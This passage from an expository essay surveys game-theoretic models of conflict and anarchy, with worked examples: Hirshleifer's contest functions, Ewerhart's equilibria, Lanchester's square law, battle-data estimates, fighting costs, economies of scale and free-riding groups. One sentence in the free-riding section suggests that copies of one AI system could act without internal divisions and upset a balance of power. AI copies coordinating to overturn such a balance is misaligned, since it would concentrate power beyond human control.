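The collapse is also less complete. In the ratio form with m above 1, the smaller holding shrinks towards zero, whereas here it settles at some positive size. Of 300 hectares, the smaller actor keeps about 21 and farms 16. If it needs an income of 20 to survive, it still disappears and leaves a dominant power. If it needs only 10, a very unequal anarchy can last indefinitely.

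The weak side's ability to recover depends on Hirshleifer's refuges. On 100 hectares, an actor that had lost all its land would win back 27 per cent of it in the next round, which is possible only if it still had somewhere to fight from. The calculation also assumes that k and f stay constant as R grows. But actors might arm less as they become richer, or a lead of ten soldiers might matter less among thousands than among dozens. If the value of a lead depended only on its percentage size, the ratio form would apply again and total resources would no longer affect the result.

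### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

In Hirshleifer's 1989 examples, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium if both sides value the prize highly and neither values it far more than the other does. Each side does best by slightly outdoing its rival, until the effort required is so great that one side would rather give up. The other can then reduce its effort, and the escalation starts again. Hirshleifer knew that the sides would have to vary their efforts unpredictably, but he did not work out how.

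Ewerhart proved that a difference-form contest between two sides has exactly one equilibrium for a broad class of random influences, including Hirshleifer's logistic version. The equilibrium is one of four types. In peace, neither side arms. In submission, only one does. In insurgency, the stronger side keeps a constant force while the weaker one usually does nothing but occasionally attacks with a force larger than its opponent's. In war, both sides vary their efforts at random.

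An insurgency arises, for example, when k is again 0.04 and the prize is worth 500 to one side and 150 to the other. By Ewerhart's equations, the stronger side keeps a standing force of about 79. The weaker side stays passive 91 per cent of the time. The other 9 per cent, it attacks with a force of about 112 and wins almost four times in five. The stronger side could prevent these attacks by keeping more troops, but the attacks are so rare that the extra troops would use up more resources than they saved. If the prize were worth 700 to the stronger side, it would keep a force of 81, which is enough to make the weaker side submit.

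Better weapons can change the type of equilibrium. In these equations, doubling the effectiveness of a side's effort has the same effect on the type as doubling the value that side puts on the prize. Two sides that each value the prize at 60 are at peace when k = 0.04, because both values are below the limit of 100. If both then double the effectiveness of their weapons, each acts as if the prize were worth 120, and they go to war. If only one side doubles its effectiveness, the other submits.

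Cheaper weapons for a side that has submitted can lead first to insurgency and then to war. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade as a possible example, since it made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. Better weapons can also end a war if they give one side such a large advantage that the other gives up, as many people believe the atomic bomb did in 1945. More uncertainty reduces conflict because it makes extra effort less useful. Ewerhart's example is the Trojan War, in which fighting regularly stopped at nightfall.

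Such cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Ewerhart concludes that progress in weapons mostly drives conflict, and found it much harder to think of a conflict that better weapons had ended peacefully. The insurgency category also depends on the assumed distribution of the random influence. If it is uniform, meaning equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side's valuation equals one exact number. More important for anarchy, the model has a fixed prize and a single contest. Its four types therefore do not cover cases where a side that submits in one round keeps too little to survive, or where the winner uses its gains to demand more in the next.

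### Lanchester's certain victory

In the difference form, doing nothing remains a useful strategy even as luck disappears. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) shows that, in contests with any number of participants, everyone who values the prize less than the second-highest valuation drops out completely when k is high enough. All of those who remain, except possibly one, still do nothing some of the time. Very decisive fighting can therefore reduce the number of contestants before anyone has lost a battle, because most of them expect to lose.

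The classic model of combat without luck is much older. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle by two equations in which each army's losses per unit of time are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the two armies' sizes, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier on each side disables opponents, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the army with the larger term wins. If armies of 200 and 100 equally effective soldiers fight to the end, the smaller army loses everyone and the larger has √(200² − 100²), or about 173, left. With 110 against 100, the larger army still wins for certain and has about 46 survivors. An army with half as many soldiers as its opponent needs them to be four times as effective to be an even match.

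This result is known as Lanchester's square law. Its exponent describes how numbers trade off against quality, while m describes how reliably the stronger side wins, so the square does not imply that m = 2. Hirshleifer pointed out that the larger army always wins in Lanchester's model, so the corresponding value of m is infinite.

Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, explains that the square law depends on aimed fire, where extra soldiers increase the damage an army does without increasing its own losses. If the armies instead fire into an area, a larger army also takes more hits, so numbers lose their special advantage over quality. The outcome is certain in both cases.

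Vandenbroucke adds a steady flow of reinforcements to the equations and applies them to the whole Pacific War. They reproduce the pattern of Japanese and Allied shipping losses well. Researchers have also compared versions of the model with single battles, including Gettysburg, Iwo Jima and Kursk. A good fit to losses does not show that m is infinite, because the equations can describe how two forces wore each other down without showing how often a force of a given size would have lost. Vandenbroucke also allows a war to end politically, when one side's casualties exceed what it will tolerate, so the side that quits may still have weapons.

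Hirshleifer thought Lanchester's equations described single combats rather than whole wars, and the distinction affects m. If a side with one and a half times its rival's force has a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle, m is 1. If the war goes to whoever wins most of nine such battles, the stronger side wins it 73 per cent of the time, as if m were about 2.5. If each battle instead decides who holds one of nine districts, the stronger side holds 60 per cent of the districts on average, and m is still 1. The same battles can therefore produce a dominant power or a stable division of territory, depending on whether they jointly decide the whole war or each decide one district.

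### Estimates from battles and wars

The threshold of m = 1 is hard to apply because no one knows the value of m in real conflicts. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found very little research that tried to estimate contest success functions for warfare. Much of that research uses the HERO data set, in which military historians coded major battles from 1600 onwards. It records the numbers of troops and, where known, artillery and tanks, along with expert ratings of qualities such as leadership and morale.

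In *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2012) constructed a formula that generalises the ratio and difference forms, so data can help to choose between them. In an earlier version, Hwang (2009) applied this approach to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Jia and Skaperdas report that the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles. That counts against using the difference form for those armies, and so against the idea that total resources affect stability. But a ratio form can fit well whether m is above or below 1.

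According to Jia and Skaperdas, the HERO data for the Second World War give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so nobody can use them to estimate a formula that depends on the difference. Even with complete data, choosing between similar formulas can take more observations than anyone could realistically collect. When Jia compared three forms using results from American professional basketball, the best was the probit, a close relative of Hirshleifer's difference form that uses the normal distribution. Basketball provides many well-recorded contests, but its results are weak evidence about armies.

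Rotte and Schmidt's 2002 analysis of the HERO battles comes closer to estimating m. According to its estimates, which Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, better leadership raises an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26, while technology has no clear effect. The attackers had on average 2.16 times the defenders' strength, and raising this ratio by one adds only about 5 points.

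This figure allows a rough estimate of m. In the ratio form, a small increase in the force ratio r raises the chance of winning, p, by m × p(1 − p)/r per unit of increase. If attackers with an average superiority win between 50 and 80 per cent of their battles, an effect of 5 points implies an m of between about 0.45 and 0.7, which is below the threshold. But Rotte and Schmidt also tried a version with the square of the force ratio, and its estimated effect is 9.5 points. The same calculation then gives an m of between about 0.8 and 1.3, so a small change in the statistical model can move the estimate across the line between stable anarchy and collapse.

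Both calculations probably understate the value of fighting effort as a whole. They hold leadership, intelligence and logistics constant, although a side that spends more on its army can improve all three. Numbers will also seem to matter less than they do if commanders send large forces against strong positions and small forces against weak ones. Jia and Skaperdas recommend excluding battles in which the course of the fighting influenced how many troops took part, a problem they consider less serious in large battles.

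Hindsight may also have biased the data. The historians knew who had won when they rated each army's leadership and morale, and may have given the winners too much credit. Reiter and Stam, who used the same data in 1998, argued that this bias was not severe, because severe bias would have produced much stronger correlations between the ratings and victory than they found. Still, hindsight would produce the kind of very large leadership effect that Rotte and Schmidt found. The battles also span several centuries, and Rotte and Schmidt divided the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, so a single value of m might not describe any of these periods well.

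*Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025), a more recent study of whole conflicts, deals better with cause and effect. It covers 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. Richer or better-armed countries may win for other reasons, such as competent government, so the study uses changes in world commodity prices, which bring sudden gains to some countries and losses to others. The paper gives the example of Libya, an oil exporter that won its first war against Chad when oil prices were high and lost the second after prices had collapsed.

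Across all the disputes, a relative windfall worth 10 per cent of GDP raised a country's chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. About a tenth of such a windfall went into military spending. If money helps only by paying for armed forces, extra military spending worth 10 per cent of GDP would therefore raise that chance by about 32 points.

Federle and colleagues call the effect large, but it does not imply a high m. If a country raises its military spending by half, from 2 to 3 per cent of GDP, its chance of winning rises by about 3 percentage points. In an even contest with m = 1, the same proportional increase in effort would add 10 points. The comparison is loose because one year's spending adds only a little to weapons bought over decades, and because the alternative to winning in these estimates is a draw, which the basic ratio form excludes. Only 1.4 per cent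 of the disputes were full-scale wars, and the rest included threats and shows of force. Hirshleifer's threshold concerns how much territory each side holds after a round of fighting, and neither the winner of a one-day battle nor the outcome of a border incident measures that directly.

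## What fighting costs

The cost of fighting can mean the price of soldiers and weapons, the extra that one side pays for them, or the destruction of things worth having. In Hirshleifer's model, a high price for arms doesn't affect stability if everyone pays it, but an actor that pays more than its rival may starve. Destruction can discourage attacks, though not always.

### A price that everyone pays

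Let b be the quantity of resources that buys one unit of fighting effort. In the examples so far b was 1, so 50 hectares' worth of spending bought 50 units of effort. With any other price, actor 1's effort is

F1 = f1 × p1 × R / b

If b is the same for both actors, it cancels out of the ratio F1/F2. Two actors that share 200 hectares with m = 2/3 each use half of their land, 50 hectares, for fighting. That land supports 50 units of effort at b = 1 and 25 units at b = 2. In both cases each actor has an income of 50, and the balance still corrects itself only if m is below 1.

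Expensive weapons don't leave more land for crops, because each weapon counts for more when the rival has fewer. An embargo that doubled the price of arms for both sides would halve the number of weapons, but each side would still devote the same amount of land to arming. Skaperdas and Vaidya count arming as conflict even without open warfare, and land that feeds a garrison is unavailable for other uses even in a year without fighting.

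The price of soldiers does matter under the difference form, because the same lead in land buys a smaller lead in soldiers when they cost more. The condition for a stable equal division becomes kfR/b < 2, where b is the price. On 300 hectares, with k = 0.04 and fighting shares of 25 per cent, the left-hand side is 3 at b = 1, so a small lead grows. At b = 2 it is 1.5, and a small lead disappears. Cheaper arms can therefore destroy an equal balance, as growth in territory can. A price common to both sides also matters in Hausken's 2006 model of groups with free-riding members, but there costlier fighting makes the balance easier to upset.

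### When one side fights more cheaply

One actor may have iron nearby while its rival has to import it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas distinguish such a difference in cost from an advantage in battle. Each gun is equally effective whoever holds it, but one side can afford more guns. If the two actors' unit costs are b1 and b2, the steady state becomes

p1/p2 = [(f1/b1)/(f2/b2)]^(m/(1−m))

Suppose actor 1 pays a quarter of what actor 2 pays. If both spent the same fraction of their land on fighting, actor 1 would end up with 80 per cent of the land at m = 0.5 and 99.6 per cent at m = 0.8. But the actors choose their fighting shares, and they do so by the same rule as when their costs were equal, because a 1 per cent increase in spending buys 1 per cent more effort at any price. Under that rule, the actor with less land spends a larger fraction of it on fighting. Write r for p1/p2 and c for the cost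 ratio b2/b1, which is 4 here. Putting both actors' fighting shares into the steady state gives

r^(1/m) = c(1 − m + r)/(1 + (1 − m)r)

In the solution, actor 1 gets about 70 per cent of the land at m = 0.5 and 88 per cent at m = 0.8. The table shows the results for 200 hectares, with actor 1's figure first in each pair.

| m | Actor 1's share of the land | Fighting shares | Incomes | Income of each at equal costs |
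|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% and 41% | 107 and 36 | 66.7 |
| 0.67 | 79% | 30% and 61% | 111 and 16 | 50.0 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 32% and 78% | 120 and 5 | 33.3 |

The weaker actor's extra effort keeps it from losing nearly everything, but leaves it little to live on. At m = 0.8 it holds 24 hectares but can farm only five of them.

Whether the weaker actor survives depends on the viability minimum. If that minimum is an income of 20 for each actor, both can survive up to m = 0.89 when their costs are equal, but only up to about m = 0.63 when one actor's costs are four times the other's. At m = 0.5 the weaker actor could survive even if its cost per unit of effort were 13 times its rival's, but at m = 0.8 it could survive only up to about 1.4 times.

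The division of land still corrects itself in all these cases, because m is below 1. The anarchy fails only because one of its two members cannot live on its share.

A difference in cost also makes a negotiated peace harder. If the actors disarmed and divided the land equally, each would have an income of 100. At m = 0.5, the actor with the lower fighting cost already has an income of 107, so it would accept disarmament only if it kept more than half of the land. It also has less reason to fear decisive weapons. As m rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its income grows from 107 to 120, while the incomes of two actors with equal costs would halve.

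### Losses that deter an attack

Hirshleifer's contestants must fight in every round, so destruction only makes them poorer. In *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017), rulers choose whether to attack their neighbours or stay at peace. Each ruler has a kingdom with some resources. An attacker commits everything it has, and the winner takes the loser's whole kingdom.

The chance of winning follows the ratio form, with each side's resources as its effort and an exponent γ in place of m. If γ is above 1, the technology of war is rich-rewarding, meaning that a fight raises the expected resources of the richer side. When war destroys nothing, such a technology leads to conquest until one ruler is left. Dziubiński and colleagues then let each war destroy a fraction δ of the two sides' combined resources. A ruler with resources x that attacks a neighbour with resources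 y can expect

p × (x + y) × (1 − δ)

where p is its chance of winning. The attack pays only if this is more than x.

Suppose a ruler has 10 units of resources, fighting destroys 20 per cent of the two sides' combined resources, and γ = 16, which is decisive enough that a side with 10 units beats one with 9 units 84 per cent of the time. The ruler is almost certain to beat a neighbour with 1 unit, but would have only 8.8 units left. The neighbour would need more than 2.5 units for the prize to cover the loss. Against a neighbour with 10 units, the ruler has an even chance of ending up with 16, which is worth only 8 on average. By this formula, the ruler gains from attacking a neighbour with between 2.5 and about 9.65 units, and loses on average from attacking a poorer or richer one.

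A poor kingdom can therefore keep two strong ones apart. Dziubiński and colleagues use the same values of γ and δ in an example with three kingdoms in a row. The first has 10 units, the middle one is poor, and the last has 9. If the two strong kingdoms shared a border, the richer one would attack, because it could expect about 12.8 units, but here it has to conquer the middle kingdom first.

If the middle kingdom has 1 unit, the richer ruler comes out of the first war with 8.8 units, slightly weaker than its real target. It has a 41 per cent chance of winning the second war, which would leave it with 14.2 units, so it can expect to end up with about 5.9. If the middle kingdom has 2 units, the ruler comes out of the first war with 9.6, wins the second 74 per cent of the time, and can expect to end up with about 11. If the middle kingdom has less than 1.79 units, nobody attacks and all three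 kingdoms survive. If it has more, one of the rulers attacks, and either one or two rulers remain.

A middle kingdom is worth conquering for its own sake only if it has more than 2.5 units. If it has 2, the richer ruler attacks it only to reach the kingdom beyond. A buffer state can therefore lose its protection by becoming a little richer, even if it is still too poor to be worth conquering for its own sake.

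The example relies on a strong assumption about losses. Conquering a kingdom that has 1 unit destroys 2.2 units, so most of the loss must fall on the conqueror. If war instead destroyed 20 per cent of the loser's resources and none of the winner's, the richer ruler would have 10.8 units after the first war and win the second about 95 per cent of the time. Poverty alone would not protect a country, though a poor country might well impose heavy losses if it has mountains or a determined resistance.

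The more decisive war is, the more destruction it takes to keep the peace. By the same formula, a richer ruler cannot gain from attacking anyone once losses exceed about 17 per cent at γ = 2, 30 per cent at γ = 4 and 43 per cent at γ = 16. This threshold rises because the richer side becomes more likely to win, but it never exceeds 50 per cent. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that, for any connected set of kingdoms and any rich-rewarding technology of this kind, small enough losses leave the result of conquest unchanged and large enough losses bring lasting peace.

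A dislike of risk has a similar effect even if war destroys nothing. If a ruler's satisfaction equals the square root of its resources, it gets 3.16 from 10 units and 4.47 from 20. An even chance of 20 units or nothing then gives it 2.24 on average, which is 29 per cent less than it gets from keeping 10 units. Dziubiński and colleagues show that such a ruler behaves as if war had a cost of that size.

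Losses can also encourage attacks. If γ is below 1, the technology is poor-rewarding, and a fight raises the poorer side's expected resources. Peace may then depend on the fear that a first war will set off others until only one ruler is left. Heavy losses can make those later wars unattractive, and a ruler who no longer expects the first war to spread has less reason to avoid starting it.

### Arming for a settlement

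The fraction destroyed may also depend on how heavily the two sides are armed. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo study two parties that produce a common stock of goods and either fight over it or negotiate how to divide it. More weapons improve a party's chance of winning a war and its position in a negotiation, but they also destroy more of the goods if there is a war.

Chang and Luo find that two evenly matched parties always arm more heavily when they settle than when they fight. Each extra weapon destroys some of what the parties hope to win if they fight, but not if they settle, so parties that intend to fight have more reason to hold back. This result compares settlement with war, so it does not mean that more destructive weapons lead to more arming.

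In the guns-and-butter example, when the two countries divided the butter, each turned its 100 units of resources into 50 guns and 50 units of butter. Suppose they instead fight for all the butter, and destruction rises with the square of the total number of guns, so that 80 guns destroy about 13 units. In equilibrium, each country then makes only 40 guns. Together they produce 120 units of butter, of which about 107 survive. With an even chance of winning, each country can expect about 53 units on average, compared with 50 from settling. Both therefore do slightly better by fighting, even though neither has misjudged the other's strength.

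If war instead destroyed a fixed 20 per cent of the butter, making fewer guns would not reduce the share destroyed. The countries would make 50 guns each, fighting would be worth only 40 to each, and they would do better to settle. Chang and Luo report that Garfinkel and Skaperdas assumed a fixed proportion in a model from 2000 and found that settling is always better than fighting when there is only one period.

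The order of decisions also matters. Chang and Luo assume that each party decides at the same time how many weapons to make and whether to fight. But if the two countries can still negotiate after making 40 guns each, they have no reason to fight, because they could divide the 120 units of butter peacefully and have 60 each instead of the 53 they expect from a war. Each would foresee this and make more guns to strengthen its claim, which would bring them back to 50 guns and 50 units of butter each. The case for fighting is therefore strongest where the parties cannot negotiate after arming.

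Smith and colleagues tested how destruction affects conflict in a 2014 laboratory experiment, which Chang and Luo describe. Participants interacted repeatedly with either cheap or expensive weapons, and the damage either depended on the number of weapons or did not. Conflict was least frequent when weapons were cheap and damage grew with their number, and most frequent when weapons were cheap but damage did not depend on their number. The participants seem to have avoided wars that heavy arming would have made more destructive, which looks more like deterrence than a preference for fighting over a costly settlement.

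### The cost of staying armed

Fighting is destructive, which gives rivals a reason to settle now, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that this may not be enough if the rivals care about the future. A settlement leaves both sides armed and facing the same problem in the next round, while a victory can change their positions for a long time.

In the earlier example of two countries with 50 guns each, war can be better than a settlement if a single war would eliminate the loser. The war destroys 20 per cent of that round's butter, so each country can expect 40 units from fighting, compared with 50 from a settlement. But the winner then controls all 200 units of resources and no longer needs guns, so it can produce 200 units of butter in every later round. An even chance of that is worth 100. War therefore gives each country 10 fewer units of butter now and an expected 50 more in each later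 round. Even if only one more round followed, a country would prefer war as long as it valued butter in that round at more than a fifth of butter now.

Lasting damage is a much stronger deterrent. If the war permanently ruined 30 per cent of all resources, the winner could produce only 140 units in each later round. An even chance of 140 is worth 70, which is still more than the 50 units each country gets from an armed peace. Very patient countries would be deterred only if war permanently ruined more than half of the resources. Less damage would deter them if they could keep the peace with fewer guns. At 25 guns each, for example, peace would give each country 75 units per round, and permanent damage of just over a quarter would be enough.

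A cost therefore protects a balance when an actor can avoid it by not attacking and when it exceeds what victory would gain. The cost of staying armed weakens the balance, because the actors bear it in peacetime and winning a final war would end it. A weapon that is expensive to maintain and devastating to use has both effects. The more an armed peace costs, the more destructive war has to be to deter either side from trying to end the rivalry for good.

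## Economies of scale and the number of contenders

In the examples so far, an actor with twice as much land had twice the fighting power. But one large army can do things that two separate small ones cannot, such as hold back a reserve or train specialists, and these economies of scale in fighting can destroy a balance that would otherwise last. There may also be economies of scale in production, as when a large farm produces more per hectare than a small one. These mainly affect who can live on their share, unless the actors buy their arms with what they produce.

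### Scale in fighting and in production

Suppose that an actor's fighting power grows as the size of its effort to the power s:

F1 = (f1 × p1 × R)^s

An actor that doubles in size doubles its fighting power if s = 1, multiplies it by 2.8 if s = 1.5, and quadruples it if s = 2. Lanchester's square law corresponds to s = 2. The linear law that Hausken also lists, for armies that fire into an area, corresponds to s = 1.

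With this change, the rule that links each division of land to the next becomes

new p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^(sm) × (old p1/p2)^(sm)

The product sm replaces m, so the balance corrects itself only if sm is below 1. The table shows what happens to two actors with equal fighting shares when m = 0.6 and one starts with 10 per cent more land.

| Round | s = 1 (sm = 0.6) | s = 1.5 (sm = 0.9) | s = 2 (sm = 1.2) |
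|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 38.6 |

With s = 1.5 the lead fades slowly, but with s = 2 the larger actor has over 97 per cent of the land after twenty rounds. Fighting is equally decisive in all three columns, since a given lead in fighting power brings the same success in each. The outcomes differ because a given lead in land brings a larger lead in fighting power when s is higher.

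Even when the balance holds, economies of scale reduce the actors' incomes. The actors choose how much land to put into fighting as if m had been multiplied by s. On 200 hectares, two identical actors with m = 0.6 and s = 1 each put 43 per cent of their land into fighting and have an income of 57. If s rises to 1.5, each puts in 82 per cent and has an income of 18. Land is worth more to each actor as a source of future fighting power, so both fight harder for it, but neither gains any.

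If a historian estimates m from battles and measures effort by the number of soldiers, the estimate already includes any advantage that numbers bring on the battlefield, and multiplying it by s would count that advantage twice. The estimate does not include economies of scale in raising an army. A state with twice the land may field more than twice as many soldiers, for instance because it still needs only one arsenal and one tax office.

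Hirshleifer's production function has a parameter, h, which Hausken sets to 1, as do the examples so far. By contrast, if output equals the cultivated land to the power h, changing h does not change the fighting shares or the division of land, because for any h, the fighting share that gives an actor the most cultivated land in the long run also gives it the most output.

Economies of scale reduce a small actor's income. Suppose h = 1.5, in units chosen so that 50 cultivated hectares still yield 50 units of income. An actor that cultivates 25 hectares then gets about 18 units instead of 25. If it needs 20 to survive, it disappears, although its land and army are no smaller than before.

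Production and fighting are separate only if actors arm directly from their land, for example by settling soldiers on it. If they buy arms with their output, a large actor benefits from scale in both production and fighting, and the condition for stability becomes h × s × m < 1. With m = 0.6, the balance survives when s = 1.5 and h = 1 (the product is 0.9) and when s = 1 and h = 1.2 (0.72). It collapses when s = 1.5 and h = 1.2, because the product is then 1.08.

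### What works against size

Large actors also have handicaps. One is that their troops have farther to travel, since the border of a territory with four times the area is about twice as far from its centre. This can be added to the case in the table that collapsed, with m = 0.6 and s = 2, by letting fighting power fall by a constant percentage with each unit of distance. If a ruler of the whole 200 hectares would have only 30 per cent of its power left at the border, two equal actors would each have 43 per cent left at theirs.

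If one actor has four times as much land as the other, it keeps 34 per cent of its power at the border, while the smaller actor keeps 58 per cent. After one round, the ratio between them falls from 4 to 3.8, and it keeps falling towards equality. But if the ratio starts at 15, it rises to 15.3 in the next round, and the smaller actor is eventually eliminated. The tipping point lies between 11 and 12. Distance can thus preserve a balance among actors of roughly similar size even when sm is above 1, but it cannot save a very small one. The larger actor's handicap is limited because its border can never be farther away than the edge of the whole territory, whereas the smaller actor's disadvantage grows without limit as its relative size shrinks.

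A large force is also harder to command, since orders and reports pass through more people and some units wait while others fight. If these problems reduce s to 0.8, the balance corrects itself even at m = 1.2, because sm is 0.96.

An actor can try to solve such problems by organising itself better, but this may concentrate power within it. Papazyan describes the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels proposed in 1911. Michels argued that large groups set up hierarchies because they find it hard to coordinate, a difficulty that researchers call scalar stress, and that the hierarchies then put power into the hands of a few. On this view, a large group may be able to preserve the balance of power with its rivals, or defeat them, only if a few of its own members come to dominate the rest.

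### Groups whose members free-ride

A group of people may also fight less hard than its size suggests because its members leave the fighting to one another. The balance in Hausken's 2006 model can therefore last at m above 1, even if each member needs a high income.

Free riding can have this effect in two ways, and Hirshleifer's steady state makes it possible to separate them. The simpler one is that it reduces waste. Suppose that two groups of ten families share 200 hectares, that m = 0.9, and that each family decides how much of its own plot to give up for the common defence. The group divides any land it wins equally. A family therefore bears the whole cost of its contribution but receives a tenth of the gain, and the rule for choosing a fighting share becomes

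f1/(1 − f1) = (1 − p1) × m/((1 − m)n)

where n is the number of families in the group. With n = 10, each family puts 31 per cent of its land into fighting. Two actors without internal divisions would put in 82 per cent. The income of each group is 69 instead of 18, so both can meet a much stricter survival minimum. Free riding has partly disarmed them, without any agreement between the groups.

This benefit depends on free riding in both groups. If one group acted as a single decision-maker while the families in the other kept free riding, the free-riding group would end up with about 13 per cent of the land. Copies of one AI system might have no separate interests, and such a group could upset a balance that free riding had maintained.

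Less waste cannot by itself make the balance stable above m = 1, because an actor that gains land still gains fighting power in proportion. The balance can be stable above m = 1 only if free riding gets worse as a group grows. Suppose a group takes in new members as it wins land, and each member contributes 25 per cent less whenever the group doubles. Total effort then grows by half with each doubling, which corresponds to s = 0.585, and the balance is stable as long as m is below 1.71. If each member's contribution fell by half, total effort would not grow, and the groups would return to equality at any m.

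The threshold can also disappear without free riding. Hausken's 2005 model, in which the contenders fight only over output, also covers groups with separate members. Fighting between groups uses up a fraction (K − 1)m/[1 + (K − 1)m] of each member's resources, where K is the number of groups. This fraction stays below 100 per cent for any m and does not depend on the number of members in a group, so secure resources are enough to prevent a collapse, whether or not members free ride.

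Members of a group may also fight each other over its winnings. In the 2005 model, with two groups of ten and a decisiveness of 1 at both levels, each member spends 50 per cent of its resources on fighting the other group, 47 per cent on fighting within its own group, and less than 3 per cent on production. Internal division may therefore stop a group from conquering its neighbour without making its members better off.

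The balance in Hausken's 2006 model weakens gradually instead of breaking at a threshold. It is easier to upset when decisiveness is high, when fighting is costly, and when groups differ in fighting efficiency. More surprisingly, it is also easier to upset when groups are equal in size. A likely reason is that effort has its largest effect in an even contest. With decisiveness at m = 2, a side that increases its effort by 10 per cent raises its share by nearly 5 percentage points if it started with half, but by less than 2 points if it started with 90 per cent.

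### Growth without conquest

An actor can also become dominant without taking anything from others. Suppose two herders have 120 and 80 cattle and never raid each other. The larger herd grows by 6 per cent a year and the smaller by 3 per cent, perhaps because the richer owner can afford better pasture and breeding stock. After fifty years the larger herd is more than six times the size of the smaller, and after a hundred years it contains 96 per cent of all the cattle. The poorer owner then has over 1,500 cattle and is in no danger of falling below a survival minimum, but depends on the restraint of a neighbour with more than 26 times as many.

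Raiding would have prevented this. Suppose that a contest for all the cattle follows each year's growth, with m = 0.5 and equal fighting shares. The herds settle at a ratio of about 1.03 to one. Even at m = 0.9, the ratio is only about 1.3. Whenever m is below 1, a contest returns some of the larger side's gains to the smaller side. A peace that makes property secure ends this transfer as well as the waste of fighting. But the comparison makes raiding look better than it is, because it assumes that the herds would grow just as fast if their owners spent much of their effort on fighting and expected to lose part of any increase.

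If larger herds grow proportionally faster, raiding may not be enough to restore the balance. Suppose that a herd that is 10 per cent larger also grows by about 1 per cent more between contests, and that this advantage rises with the ratio of the herds. Growth then raises the ratio to the power 1.1 before each contest, so the balance corrects itself only if 1.1 × m is below 1. This lowers the limit on m from 1 to about 0.91.

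People can shift the balance of power between groups by moving from one to the other. In Hausken's 2005 model, individuals migrate between two groups until they would earn the same in either. If both groups are equally productive but one needs only a quarter of the resources to fight equally hard, that group ends up with twice as many members as the other at m = 1 and 2.8 times as many at m = 3. A more productive group loses members, because everyone's output goes into a common pool and people can share in the productive group's output while belonging to the group that is better at seizing it.

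In the same paper, groups grow and shrink through births and deaths, and births depend on income. Nobody dies in battle, but a group that keeps losing its output may become too poor to replace the members who die naturally, and eventually die out. Without resource limits or fighting inside the groups, each group either grows without end or disappears. Internal fighting keeps groups from growing indefinitely, and if it is infinitely decisive, it reduces a group to a single member.

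### How many contenders can survive

In Hirshleifer's steady state, the limit on sm is the same for two actors as for twenty. The number of actors matters because of the viability minimum, y. Each of N identical actors has an income of (1 − m)R/(N − m), and solving for the number at which this just equals y gives

N ≤ m + (1 − m)R/y

A large number of contenders together use up a fraction of the land close to m, so roughly (1 − m)R is left to live on, and dividing that by y gives approximately the number it can support. On 200 hectares, with a minimum of 10, twenty actors could survive in peace. Under anarchy the limits are much lower:

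| m | Most survivors | Fighting share | Income of each | Income with one more actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 47% | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 63% | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 82% | 18.2 | 9.5 |

Above m = 0.947, even two actors could not both survive. Economies of scale in fighting also reduce the number of actors that can survive, because sm replaces m in the formula. With m = 0.6, eight actors can survive if s = 1, but only two if s = 1.5. Economies of scale can therefore bring a world of many actors close to domination by one, even though a balance between two would remain stable.

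Newcomers will keep arriving as long as they can expect to earn more than the minimum needed to subsist. At m = 0.5, entry continues until there are ten actors, each barely above the minimum, and a single bad harvest could eliminate some of them. At m = 0.9, entry stops at two actors, each earning nearly twice the minimum. A third would push all three below it, and the one that drops out might be one of the original two.

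These limits assume that newcomers bring nothing with them. If each brought 100 hectares, each actor's income at m = 2/3 would fall from 50 with two actors to about 36 with ten, but never below 33, so any number could survive if they needed no more than 33 each. In Hausken's 2005 model, by contrast, the actors fight over a common pool of output. If the contenders are single actors with 100 units of resources each, their incomes at m = 2/3 fall from 60 with two contenders to about 14 with ten, and continue to fall towards zero as more join. With more contenders, each keeps a smaller share of what it adds to the pool, so it has less reason to produce.

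In the 2006 paper, Hausken finds that when group members free-ride, the number of groups that can last falls with decisiveness but rises with the cost of fighting. In Hirshleifer's model of single actors, decisiveness has the same effect, but a price of arms that everyone pays does not change the number that can last. The price can matter for groups if their members respond by spending less on fighting in total. More of each group's resources then go into production, so more groups can reach the survival minimum. In that case, costly fighting would allow more groups to coexist but also make their balance easier to upset.

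### Why equality may fail in a large group

Papazyan's model from December 2025 gives the number of contenders a more direct role. The contenders are lineages, such as political dynasties, but each can also represent a social group. Every generation inherits a stock of power, such as weapons, connections or the means to lobby. The stock shrinks without upkeep, and adding to it costs more per unit the faster a lineage does so. In each period the lineages compete for a fixed quantity of resources, which the winner consumes. Their chances of winning follow the difference form, with λ in place of k.

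A lineage adds to its power until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. Under the difference form, with a prize worth 1, the gain from a little more power is

λ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the lineage's chance of winning. The gain is largest at p = 1/2 and small for anyone almost certain to win or lose. This produces two opposite forces. Rivals who are closely matched push each other to accumulate, and none can pull far ahead because rapid accumulation is so expensive. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. A lineage that has fallen far behind gains little from another unit of power and lets its stock decay, which Papazyan calls the discouragement effect.

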